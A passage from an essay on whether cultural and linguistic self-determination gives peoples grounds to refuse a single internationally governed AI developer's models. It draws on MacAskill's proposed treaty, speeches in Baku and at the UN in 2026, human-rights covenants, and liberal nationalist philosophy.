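# Cultural and linguistic self-determination as grounds for refusing a single AI developer's systems

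## The proposal for a single developer and the cultural objection to it

Cultural self-determination is a people's claim to direct the development of its own culture. Linguistic self-determination is a language community's claim to decide on the use, recording and development of its language. Both claims are much older than artificial intelligence, and peoples have raised them against empires, national school systems and foreign broadcasters. They now bear on a proposal to give one internationally governed body a legal or practical monopoly on training frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

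The main argument for a single developer is safety, because a developer without competitors can stop and check its work. The cultural objection is that every model comes with particular languages, values and political assumptions, and a monopoly would bring the same ones to every country that used its models. Peoples who had no part in choosing them would lose some control over their own culture.

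### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer collects trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, splits them into short fragments and has the model predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. By the end, the model has learned grammar, facts and many of the assumptions of the people who wrote the text.

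At this stage, the developer decides which sources to include, how much of each language to use, and what to filter out as low-quality or offensive, though nobody writes values into the weights by hand. A language with little text online will make up a tiny share of the training data unless the developer seeks out or commissions more.

After pretraining, a model only continues the text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers, and people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one; the developer then trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Some developers also write a model constitution, a set of rules of behaviour that they train the model to follow (OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec). Values enter more openly here, because someone has to decide which requests the model refuses, which questions it treats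 as having a right answer and which as disputed, and what it assumes about a user who hasn't described themselves. A model's default is the answer it gives when nobody has told it whose norms to follow.

How much others can change the result afterwards depends on what the developer hands over. A customer with access through an application programming interface (API) sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. They can add a written instruction, such as a request to answer for readers in Baku, and can train the model further to some extent if the developer sells that service. A customer who holds the weights can continue training the model on its own machines, but neither customer can change what went into pretraining.

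### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill set out one of the more concrete designs for a single developer in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note with a plain-English draft treaty. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began building a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

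He calls the note work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to continue. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics and is not confident that an international project is desirable at all. His main hesitations are about the novelty of the arrangement, bureaucracy and bad decisions, and the concentration of power, not about culture or language.

Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. MacAskill concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to achieve any international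 control. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train any model without the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks that any approved model could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is high enough that smaller national models would fall below it, and the project could change it as techniques improved. The project would hire one or more companies to do the training, and MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

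A non-member country that kept to the training limit and attacked no member would be in good standing. It would get restricted API access at a low price, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all of this and be excluded from AI-related trade. Two other provisions are important for culture, although MacAskill does not discuss them in that light. Only members could buy frontier chips, so a non-member would find it harder to train even a permitted national model. The founders would hold the weights in encrypted parts, so a non-member could adapt the shared model only as far as the API allowed. Developers already set such limits. OpenAI, for example, publishes rules on how far a local version of its models may depart from the global one.

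### Who would set the constitution

Votes in the project would follow equity. MacAskill divides it as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserve for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. A short list of major decisions, including constraints on the model constitution, would need two-thirds. The nine founders would together hold 67%, enough to pass these decisions. Even if all the other countries bought the entire equity reserve and voted together, they would hold only 33%, a third of a percentage point too little to block one.

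The founders' margin is thin, which gives outsiders some leverage when founders disagree. The eight smaller founders average just under 1.9% each. If one of average size dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65.1% and would need another point and a half from outsiders. But no majority of either kind can form without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48%.

In the body of his note, MacAskill adds a second condition for major decisions, the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits it. This matters most to the smaller founders. Under the treaty text alone, the United States and outside buyers holding another 14.7% could change the constitution without the support of any other founder. The second condition would prevent this. Countries outside the founding group get no veto under either version.

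Companies may buy equity but may not vote, and the draft leaves open whether their equity still counts in the total. If it does not, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52/77 of the voting equity, or 67.5%, and could set the constraints on the constitution alone. A revised treaty could rule this out in a sentence, and MacAskill presumably did not intend it, since one of his two main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

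A country of 10 million people that stays in good standing and invests nothing would receive about 0.03% of the project. Half of the 10% reserve is divided equally among some 195 countries, which gives each about 0.026%. The other half is divided by population, which adds about 0.006% for 10 million out of roughly 8.2 billion people. It is unclear whether this share carries votes, because the draft ties votes to equity in general but lists only profits, access and assurances among the benefits for non-members. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a seat in a project of that size would cost more than $10 billion.

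It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour would require a two-thirds vote. MacAskill's example of a constraint is a rule against the AI being loyal to any single country or person, and elsewhere he refers to the "fundamental aspects" of the constitution. A rule about how to answer questions on marriage or the duties of children might not qualify, and the list of major decisions does not include the choice of pretraining data. As the draft is written, a simple majority would decide such matters, which means the United States would decide them, or in practice whichever company holds the contract.

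MacAskill has a reply to the charge of narrowness. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note from Forethought, defends giving ultimate authority over the constitution to a coalition of democracies instead of to all countries. The governing board would hold that authority by default. Moving from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. On this reckoning, most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy.

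This is a strong argument against autocracy but a weak answer to the cultural objection, because it concerns how many people are represented rather than which peoples. A coalition can represent several hundred million people and still leave out most of the world's languages. MacAskill can also point out that the arrangement is provisional, since the treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That helps somewhat, but the provisional period could still be long enough for a child who starts school in 2030 to finish before the permanent settlement.

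### The argument step by step

The cultural objection is easier to test in separate premises.

1. No model is culturally neutral. Its training data and its rules of behaviour favour some languages, values and political assumptions over others.
2. A single developer would set the defaults for everyone who uses frontier AI.
3. Those defaults shape the cultures of the people who use the models.
4. A people has a claim to control what shapes its culture in this way.
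5. Adaptation, meaning any local change to how a shared model behaves, does not restore that control.

Therefore a people may refuse the single developer's systems.

These premises are of different kinds. Researchers can measure whether models lean towards the values of particular countries, and can try to measure whether users drift towards what a model tells them. The premise about defaults depends on how the institution is designed, and under MacAskill's rules it seems well supported for frontier models. Whether a people has the claim in premise 4 is a question for philosophy and law. Premise 5 is partly technical, because it concerns what further training can change, and partly political, because somebody has to permit the change.

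The conclusion does not quite follow, because a genuine claim can still be outweighed. A defender of the single developer might grant all five premises and answer that rival frontier projects carry a risk of catastrophe, which no people may impose on others for the sake of its culture. The objector must then add either that the cultural claim outweighs the gain in safety, or that the same safety is possible with several development centres, each able to train a capable model on data and rules of its own choosing. Much of the disagreement is about this added premise, which short statements of the objection tend to omit.

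"Refuse" can also mean three different things. A people might decline to use the models. Under the draft treaty it would lose only the use of them, because good standing depends on keeping to the training limit and on peaceful conduct, not on buying anything. Its government might decline to join, and then it loses its vote and its access to frontier chips. Or it might reject the limit and train a frontier model of its own, and then it loses all its AI trade. The hard question for a proponent of the project is whether a people has the right to build a rival, since the right to do without the models is easy to grant.

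A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, already set the defaults that most users meet. A monopoly would remove the alternatives. At present, a ministry that dislikes one model's assumptions can license another or pay to have a new one trained, and developers have some commercial reason to care. The objection is strongest when it is about losing these alternatives, and weaker when it is about foreign influence as such, which exists even without a monopoly.

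### Baku and New York, autumn 2026

Governments have begun to make the cultural complaint in public. On 27 October 2026, Rashad Hasanov, Azerbaijan's deputy minister of digital development and transport, spoke at a forum on intercultural dialogue in Baku. Trend's *Azerbaijan prepares native-language AI models for state services* (2026) gives his main example. Hasanov said that an AI asked how a family should care for an elderly parent will suggest professional care. In most Azerbaijani homes the parent lives with the family, which he called "an integral part of who we are" rather than a choice of service. He described the AI's answers as incomplete and the product of a limited cultural perspective, but did not claim they were false. He also asked whose values people absorb when they look at the world through a screen.

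He also said that questions in a language with a million speakers may get shorter and poorer answers than questions in a language with a billion, and that the system may shift towards English. Global companies will not build Azerbaijani models for a market of 10 million people, so the government is building its own for use in public services. Trend's *Baku hosts panel on intercultural digital competence in AI era* reports that, at the same event, Ulfan Aliyev of Azerbaijan's National AI Center argued that legal AI must learn from local sources in Azerbaijani, since even a simple translation can change a law's meaning.

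This is a politician's illustration rather than a measurement, but it closely fits the first three premises. It also shows why the stages of training matter. The answer about professional care could come from pretraining text dominated by care homes and paid carers, from raters who preferred a list of services, or from a constitution that treats living arrangements as an individual's choice among options. A written instruction might correct the problem if it comes from the constitution, but a problem from pretraining may be harder to correct. Aliyev's point about legal texts suggests a lack of local material, which no instruction can supply.

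Hasanov blames the market for the neglect of Azerbaijani, which weakens the objection, because a single developer answerable to governments could decide to pay for small languages that no company finds profitable. MacAskill's version has investors who expect a return and no clause on languages, but a single developer could be given such a clause. The objector therefore has to explain why a well-funded duty to serve Azerbaijani speakers would not be enough. The objector would probably answer that speakers could be served well and still lack control, which is the subject of premise 4.

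Hasanov ended this part of his speech by calling home-grown models "a matter of sovereignty". That word covers several complaints. A week earlier, at a graduation ceremony on 20 October, he had warned that the major AI applications endanger national security by sending data abroad, according to Report's *Rashad Hasanov* (2026). Azerbaijan could address that concern by running a foreign model on servers in Baku and keeping all data in the country, but the model would still recommend professional care for the elderly. Asking what would satisfy the objector helps distinguish the grounds for refusal. If control over servers, data or legislation would be enough, the ground is not cultural.

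On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, the administration's new word for AI. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports him saying that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should "do the same for your people". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said a prosperous future would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not from "a global regulator".

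This argument is about who holds authority. Kratsios came closest to a cultural objection when he spoke of the duty to safeguard citizens' "liberty and way of life", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He did not go on to mention language, or values that a foreign model might displace.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to monopoly more directly. In remarks reproduced in The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*, he said every country should be free to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the market, and he accused a few major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He was objecting to a monopoly over technological advantage, and his target was an American-led supply-chain alliance, so his argument only resembles the cultural objection. He also warned that rival blocs would split technical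 standards and leave systems incompatible, which is if anything an argument for sharing. Technological advantage was still his concern two months later, when he opposed using it to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs, in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

Neither government was responding to a proposal like MacAskill's. The Irish Times reports that Norway and Finland, backed by more than 20 leaders, had asked for an institution that would set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. It would not train models. The company heads who spoke to the Council did not ask for a single developer either, though Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed a worry similar to the one behind premise 2. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow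 more powerful* reports him as saying that the most important decisions cannot be left to labs in San Francisco alone.

The UN statements are evidence that the two leading AI powers would resist a single developer, but poor evidence that their resistance would be cultural. Unlike sovereignty, which belongs to states, a cultural claim belongs to a people, who may have no state or may live as a minority in someone else's. Speakers of Talysh, a minority language in southern Azerbaijan, could make Hasanov's complaint against Hasanov's own models.

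The two grounds can even conflict. In February 2026 Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people, without waiting to become self-sufficient, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A ministry in Baku that bought the best American model and ran it well would be sovereign in that sense, but its citizens would still get the answer about professional care.

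## What cultural self-determination is and who can claim it

The fourth premise of the cultural objection is that a people has a claim to control what shapes its culture. States wrote a version of that claim into treaties in 1966. The treaties leave open who counts as a people and how much force the claim has against anyone other than the people's own government. Philosophers have tried to explain why culture should ground such a claim, and their reasons help to settle its scope.

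### The two covenants of 1966

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) and its companion, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, open with the same Article 1. It states that "All peoples have the right of self-determination", by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic ...". Its second paragraph covers natural wealth and resources and forbids depriving a people of its means of subsistence, and its third requires states to promote and respect the right. The United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant, and China has ratified only the economic, social and cultural one, so both have accepted Article 1.

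Neither covenant defines "people" or "cultural development". The paragraph on resources is about natural wealth, and extending it to a language's recordings and texts would be a bold interpretation. However, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that keeps control of its own archive, makes a comparable claim on other grounds.

The duty to respect self-determination reaches beyond a state's borders. In a July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, repeated that each state owes this duty to all the others. It treated the free pursuit of cultural development as part of "a key element" of the right, and found that Palestinian dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired the right. This finding is harder to apply to countries that depend on a foreign developer's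 API, because the dependence before the court came with an occupation, settlements and closed roads. The court also called the right peremptory, meaning that no treaty can set it aside, "in cases of foreign occupation". A government that buys access under a treaty it was free to decline is in a different position, though it may have few real alternatives.

Under Article 27 of the civil and political covenant, members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities "shall not be denied the right" to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language. They exercise this right "in community with the other members of their group", but each holds it as an individual. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994) stresses the difference between this right and the right of peoples to self-determination in Article 1, because individuals can bring complaints to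 the committee under Article 27 but not under Article 1. Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band in Alberta, complained that oil and gas drilling denied his people self-determination. The committee would not hear that claim, but it treated the same facts as a complaint about the culture of the band's members and found against Canada in 1990.

Article 27 is phrased as a prohibition, but the UN Human Rights Committee reads it as also requiring action. A state must protect minority cultures from private persons within its territory as well as from its own officials, which would cover an AI company operating there. It may also have to support a minority language so that people can keep using it, and ensure that members of the minority take an effective part in decisions that affect them. A state cannot avoid these duties by denying that the minority exists, because the committee requires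 existence to be established by objective criteria. France has tried something similar by declaring that Article 27 does not apply to it, and the committee therefore declined in 1989 to hear a Breton speaker's complaint under the article.

Under Article 2, a state owes the covenant's rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Azerbaijan therefore owes Article 27 rights to its Talysh speakers, while the United States, on the ordinary reading, owes nothing under that article to Azerbaijanis in Baku who use an American model. Enforcement is weak even within a state's own territory. The Carnegie Council's *The UN Human Rights Committee's Decisions* (2005) reports that the committee had ruled complaints inadmissible or rejected them on the merits in nearly every case. Some later complainants were more successful. In 2009, for example, the committee found that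 Peru had violated the rights of Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara herder, by diverting the water under her pastures without her community's consent.

Other articles in the same treaties favour a developer whose models cross borders. Article 19 gives everyone the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium they choose. A state may restrict this freedom by law where necessary for the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Protecting a culture is not one of these grounds, though a government could try to include it under morals. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Rights to enjoy and benefit from culture*, Article 15 of the economic, social and cultural covenant also commits states to recognise the benefits of international cooperation in science and culture. In its general comment on cultural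 life, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls the right to take part in that life interdependent with self-determination. But in discussing measures that help all cultures express themselves, the committee also asks states to protect the free flow of ideas.

### The declaration on Indigenous peoples

The United Nations has set out this right in much more detail for Indigenous peoples. In 2007 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (United Nations, 2007). Article 3 repeats the covenants' wording on self-determination with "Indigenous peoples" as the subject, and later articles apply it to particular institutions.

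| Articles | Right of Indigenous peoples | Duty of states |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | To be free from forced assimilation and from destruction of their culture | Prevent and redress any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of their cultural values |
| 11, 31 | To control and develop their heritage, traditional knowledge and literature | Give redress for cultural and intellectual property that others took without consent |
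| 13 | To revive, use and pass on their languages and writing systems | Protect this right, and make public proceedings intelligible to them, with interpreters if necessary |
| 14 | To set up and control schools that teach in their own languages | Help children get such an education where possible, including those who live elsewhere |
| 16 | To set up media in their own languages, and to use all other media without discrimination | Make state-owned media reflect Indigenous diversity, and encourage private media to do so |
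| 18, 19 | To take part in decisions through representatives they choose themselves | Consult them in good faith to obtain consent before adopting measures that may affect them |

Several of these provisions fit AI well, although the text dates from 2007. Article 8 does not require a complainant to prove intent, so it would not matter whether engineers meant a model's defaults to displace anyone's customs. Article 16 gives Indigenous peoples a right to their own media and a right to use everyone else's, which suggests that they may build their own model and also use the shared one. Under Article 41, intergovernmental organisations are to contribute to carrying out the Declaration and to establish ways for Indigenous peoples to participate in matters that affect them. MacAskill's project would be an intergovernmental organisation, but his draft treaty provides no way for Indigenous peoples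 to participate.

The Declaration also has limits. It is a resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty does. Article 19 requires states to consult in order to obtain consent, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may go ahead if consultation fails. Article 46 rules out any reading that would encourage the break-up of a state, and allows limits strictly necessary to secure the rights of others. The Declaration does not define "Indigenous". Azerbaijanis, who have a state of their own, would have to rely on Article 1 of the covenants and on instruments written for states, such as the 2005 UNESCO convention on cultural expressions.

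### Why culture might ground a claim

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, gave the most influential liberal argument in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from individual freedom.

1. A good life is one that a person has chosen and could revise.
2. To choose, people need options that mean something to them.
3. Their societal culture supplies those options and their meaning. By this Kymlicka means a culture whose institutions, from schools to workplaces, cover most of life and usually share a language.
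4. Most people can leave their own culture only at a cost that justice should not ask them to bear.
5. A minority's culture is exposed to the economic and political decisions of the majority in a way that the majority's own is not.

Fairness therefore requires some special rights for the minority, such as schools in its language or powers of self-government. Kymlicka was writing about national minorities inside liberal states, so the argument must be extended to cover a whole country's complaint against a foreign developer. The natural way to extend it is to treat Azerbaijanis as a minority in the world market. Hasanov's remark that no global company will build a model for 10 million people describes the kind of exposure premise 5 is about. Premise 3 is less secure. A Talysh-speaking engineer in Baku may work in Azerbaijani, read novels in Russian and write code with English documentation,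 and it is hard to say which single culture gives her choices their meaning.

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) begin with well-being instead of choice. They describe "encompassing groups", which are large groups whose members grow up absorbing a culture that pervades many areas of life. Members recognise one another, they don't have to achieve anything to belong, and membership is one of the main ways people identify themselves and others. They argue that people's well-being depends on success in worthwhile goals and relationships, which are products of a culture: "Familiarity with a culture determines the boundaries of the imaginable." Members therefore suffer if their culture decays or if others hold it in contempt. In their view, self-government is sometimes the only way to prevent this, and the members are usually the best judges of whether it is.

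Margalit and Raz's argument doesn't require a history of persecution. They accept that a group may suffer merely from the majority's neglect, ignorance or indifference, which is close to what speakers of small languages say about AI companies. They also argue that when a group has the right to self-determination, its decision is still binding even if it is wrong. A developer therefore could not defeat the claim by showing that its model serves Azerbaijanis better than one they would build themselves.

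But a group has this right only if it forms a substantial majority in a territory and its reasons concern its own prosperity and self-respect. The paper's example is Katanga, which could not claim self-determination to keep control of its uranium mines. A government that wanted a national model mainly to build up an industry would fail on the same ground. The new state must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and somebody must take measures to prevent grave damage to people elsewhere. Because of this last condition, the safety argument for a single developer bears on whether a people has the right at all. If rival frontier projects do carry a risk of catastrophe, a people that met every other condition would still have to deal with that risk before it could build one.

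The argument may not apply neatly to AI systems. Margalit and Raz consider their reasoning relevant to complaints about domination by multinational companies, the World Bank or powerful states, but they expressly set those complaints aside. They tie the right to territory partly because they assume that people are most affected by what happens in their own region. That assumption fits less well when a model answers questions in every country. This might widen the claim, because the influence comes from far away, or weaken it, because no territory contains the model to be governed.

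In *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), Yael Tamir argues that national self-determination does not require a separate state. She distinguishes it from self-rule, the right to take part in governing the country one lives in. A member of a minority may vote in every election and still have nowhere to live a public life in their own culture. Tamir argues that national membership is part of how people understand themselves, and that they need a public space for their culture because they cannot practise it only at home. A separate state could provide that space, but nations are too numerous and too intermixed for each to have one without injustice to the rest. She suggests regional unions that would handle economic, strategic and environmental questions and leave culture to each nation. *The Limits of National Partiality* similarly notes that many nationalists in Quebec and Scotland want some form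 of self-government but reject secession.

Tamir's argument is the most accommodating of the four to a single developer. If a people can share an army and a currency without giving up its culture, it can perhaps share the costly and dangerous part of AI development. But it is unclear whether frontier AI belongs with armies or with schools. A system that designs semiconductors is more like an army and one that teaches children to read is more like a school, but the developer may well sell one model for both.

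Charles Taylor's essay "The Politics of Recognition" (1992) argues that a demeaning picture of a group can harm its members. People form their identity in dialogue, partly by taking in how others see them, so they may come to accept that picture. Taylor concludes that public institutions owe people recognition as members of particular cultures as well as equal treatment as citizens. He defends Quebec's language laws on this basis, as an attempt to ensure that there will still be a French-speaking community in later generations. He asks people to presume that any culture that has sustained a whole society for a long time has something of value in it, and then to study it seriously. Nobody can know in advance what that study will conclude, so he does not require everyone to admire every culture.

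An AI that recommends professional care to an Azerbaijani family insults nobody, so Taylor's argument applies only indirectly, through repetition. If an AI treats a user as a departure from the norm in thousands of small exchanges, she might start to see herself that way. This psychological claim is plausible but needs evidence. The argument also implies a fairly modest remedy, because a single developer could meet Taylor's demand by studying each culture, without giving up any control.

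### Waldron's objection

Jeremy Waldron's "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992) attacks the whole approach. Waldron accepts that choices need cultural meaning but denies that the meaning must come from one culture. People pick up stories, ideals and roles from many sources, such as the Bible, Roman myths and Grimm's fairy tales. He imagines someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This person leads a meaningful life, which seems to show that nobody needs the protection of a single inherited culture. Waldron also thinks such protection does damage, because living cultures change through contact with others, and preserving one often means choosing a favoured version and forcing it on people who would have left it behind.

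Kymlicka replies that the man in San Francisco has never left his culture. He lives in the English-speaking society of the United States, which is large and open enough to give him access to Verdi and meditation. Grimm's tales reached English-speaking children in translation and were retold until they were as much a part of English-speaking culture as of German culture. The case therefore shows how much a secure culture can borrow, but it doesn't show that people can do without one.

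Kymlicka answers the charge of preserving snapshots with a distinction he had drawn in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), between the existence of a culture and its character at a given time. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, Quebecers left the Catholic Church in large numbers and changed their schools, politics and family life. The character of the culture changed enormously, but French-speaking society in Quebec continued to exist, and its own members had made the changes. Kymlicka defends only a culture's survival as a place in which people can choose, and leaves its customs to their judgement.

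This reply saves the claim but narrows it. If Azerbaijani families gradually moved their parents into care homes, the culture's character would change, and on Kymlicka's view no one could forbid that in the name of culture. Hasanov would have to argue either that a foreign system's defaults, rather than the families' own decisions, caused the change, or that the Azerbaijani language was losing its place in work and public life. The second argument is stronger, because when a language disappears from schools and offices, its speakers come close to losing a societal culture as Kymlicka defines it.

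Waldron still has a good point, though. Having a single AI developer looks less cosmopolitan than the mixture he describes. His San Franciscan borrows from many independent sources, and would have less to mix if everybody borrowed from the same model.

### Sharing a state and keeping culture apart

Two Austrian socialists designed national-cultural autonomy, an arrangement that resembles a shared AI model with local control over culture. Karl Renner, a lawyer who later became president of Austria, and Otto Bauer, their party's leading theorist, were trying to hold together the Habsburg monarchy, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and others lived in the same towns. Drawing borders between them would only have created new minorities. In *State and Nation* (1899), Renner proposed that nationality should work like religion. Each adult would declare a nationality, and everyone who declared the same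 one, wherever they lived, would form a public corporation with an elected council. The council would run the nation's schools and cultural institutions and tax its members to pay for them. The common state would keep defence, foreign policy and the economy.

Bauer added a theory of why a shared state need not produce a uniform culture. In *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907) he argued that each nation adapts foreign ideas to what it already knows and believes, so the same idea takes a different form in each nation. He expected socialism to make nations more distinct, because workers would take part in a national culture that had until then belonged to the educated. A defender of the single developer could use this argument today, but it depends on each nation having its own schools, newspapers and writers to adapt foreign ideas.

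The monarchy collapsed in 1918 without having tried the full plan. Moravia had adopted part of it in 1905, with separate Czech and German electoral rolls and school boards. The compromise calmed the provincial parliament, but it also showed how officials can come to impose a nationality that people were meant to choose. A clause of the settlement restricted children to schools whose language they knew. Czech school boards used it to reclaim children from German schools against their parents' wishes, and officials began investigating families to decide whether they were Czech or German.

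Estonia went further in its February 1925 law on cultural self-government. Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority with at least 3,000 members could use it. Enrolment was voluntary, and members could leave the roll. To gain autonomy, a minority had to enrol at least half of its adult citizens, at least half of those enrolled had to vote in the council election, and the council had to approve autonomy by a two-thirds majority. The council then ran the minority's cultural affairs, including public and private schools in its language. It could tax its members with the government's approval, and the state continued to pay for minority schools as it did for Estonian ones.

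The German minority, about 18,000 people scattered through the towns, set up its council in 1925. The Jewish minority, one of the smallest at around 4,500, did so in 1926, and its members then argued over whether schools should teach in Hebrew or Yiddish. The law worked well enough for both groups that campaigners for minorities elsewhere in Europe cited it as a model. The Russians never used it, although they were by far the largest minority. Many lived close together near the eastern border and could run their schools through local government, as the Swedes did on the coast and islands. Germany called the Baltic Germans "home" in 1939, and the Soviet Union abolished what was left of the system after occupying Estonia in 1940. Estonia passed a new law in 1993. Ingrian Finns and Swedes have since formed councils under it, but attempts to form one for the Russian minority have failed.

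A version for AI would leave the shared model with the single developer and give each language community an elected council. The council would control the data in its language, choose the people who rate answers, and set the defaults for its members. Unlike an API customer, it would have reliable funding and powers that come from law rather than from a contract the developer can change. The Estonian record suggests that this arrangement suits small, scattered and well-organised groups, but that councils do not protect them if the larger political order breaks down.

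The comparison fails in one important respect, because Renner could separate culture from the rest of government only where different institutions handled them, and in a language model the same weights handle both. An Estonian German school had its own teachers and books, so the council could largely keep the common state out of the classroom. A council that controlled only the later stages of training would work on a model whose pretraining had already mixed everybody's text together.

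### When a state speaks for a nation

Renner's councils also provided a way to decide who speaks for a people, which the covenants do not specify. Governments do so in international negotiations, and under MacAskill's treaty only governments and buyers of equity would have a formal position. A government may represent its nation well, or it may use the nation's culture to justify controlling the nation.

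Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of outsiders, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may do, usually to contain dissent or departures from custom. He thinks liberals can accept external protections that put groups on a more equal footing, provided no group uses them to dominate another, but should reject internal restrictions on members' basic freedoms.

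If a democracy with a small language, such as Iceland, pays for training data in that language and requires public offices to use a model that works well in it, that is an external protection, which Kymlicka accepts. If it stops its citizens from using any other model at home, it restricts its own members. A similar issue arose in Quebec, which once required outdoor commercial signs to be in French only. English-speaking business owners took the matter to the Human Rights Committee, which decided in 1993 that they had no claim under Article 27 because English speakers are not a minority in Canada as a whole. The committee still found a breach of their freedom of expression, because a state may choose its official language but may not dictate the language people use outside public life.

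A government that imposes an official line is harder to defend. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A government that demanded the same of a shared model could present this as protection from foreign influence, and that might be partly true. But its own citizens would lose access to other answers, which makes the demand an internal restriction on Kymlicka's test and a problem under Article 19. Citizens who cannot vote the government out have no good way to tell it that it has misjudged their culture. The version of ChatGPT planned for the United Arab Emirates will raise similar doubts about whose norms count as local. A population under an authoritarian government still has its own claim. It may need help with its language, and a single developer could provide that while declining to censor political answers.

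In the last case, a minority refuses the model its own state has built. If Talysh speakers objected to Azerbaijan's models, Baku would be the outsider, and they could claim the external protection. The law supports them more than it supports Hasanov. They can invoke Article 27 against their own government, and if they also count as Indigenous, Article 18 entitles them to choose their own representatives. But they have no standing with a single developer that deals only with states, so the institution that is supposed to protect cultures from one dominant centre could leave them facing both the developer and Baku.

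Minorities also restrict their own members. Ivan Kitok, a Sami man in Sweden, had lost his place in a reindeer-herding community under a law that limited membership to protect herding as a livelihood. In 1988 the Human Rights Committee found no violation. It held that a restriction on an individual member needs a reasonable and objective justification and must be necessary for the survival and welfare of the minority as a whole. It also took into account that the community still let him keep reindeer, though not as of right. This standard is more lenient than Kymlicka's test. A minority council that withheld its language data from outside companies could probably meet it, even if some speakers would have preferred a better chatbot. Banning those speakers from using a chatbot would be much harder to justify.

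### A right to refuse, to share control or to have support

At most, these arguments support three different rights against a single developer. The right to refuse is secure if it means declining to use the models. Nobody has to show that a foreign system is harmful before choosing to teach children without it, and forcing it on an Indigenous people would be hard to reconcile with Article 8. A government may refuse the models for its own schools and offices, but this right does not let it decide what adults may read. The right to refuse also does not easily extend to a right to build a rival frontier model. Margalit and Raz hold that the interest in a group's prosperity can justify "a considerable cost to other interests", but they make the right to self-determination conditional on preventing grave damage to other countries. A people could meet that condition by building a smaller model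 under the training limit. To exceed the limit, it would have to show that its project was safe or that the limit served some purpose other than safety.

A share of control has better legal support. The UN Human Rights Committee expects members of minorities to take part in decisions that affect their culture, and the United Nations declaration extends a similar expectation to international organisations. It is unclear how large a share would be enough. The 0.03% of equity that a country of 10 million would get under MacAskill's plan is too small to count as useful participation, and giving every people a veto over every rule would make the model unworkable. Renner's division suggests a compromise in which each people decides the questions that concern only itself and has a modest vote on the rest. A council of Azerbaijani speakers could then decide which assumptions about elderly parents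 shape the model's answers in Azerbaijani, but would have no say over its answers in Portuguese.

The right to support is a right to money and expertise for digitising text, employing raters who speak the language, and building tests that show where answers are poor. Article 39 of the declaration provides for financial and technical assistance to Indigenous peoples, including through international cooperation, and Kymlicka's argument from fairness would give other exposed cultures something similar. This is the easiest right for a single developer to honour, since it has the money and would lose no authority by spending it. Because the developer would keep that authority, support cannot replace a share of control. A developer that pays for a language out of goodwill can stop paying, and the speakers would then have good data for a model they had no power to keep in service.

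## How states have refused foreign media and technology on cultural grounds

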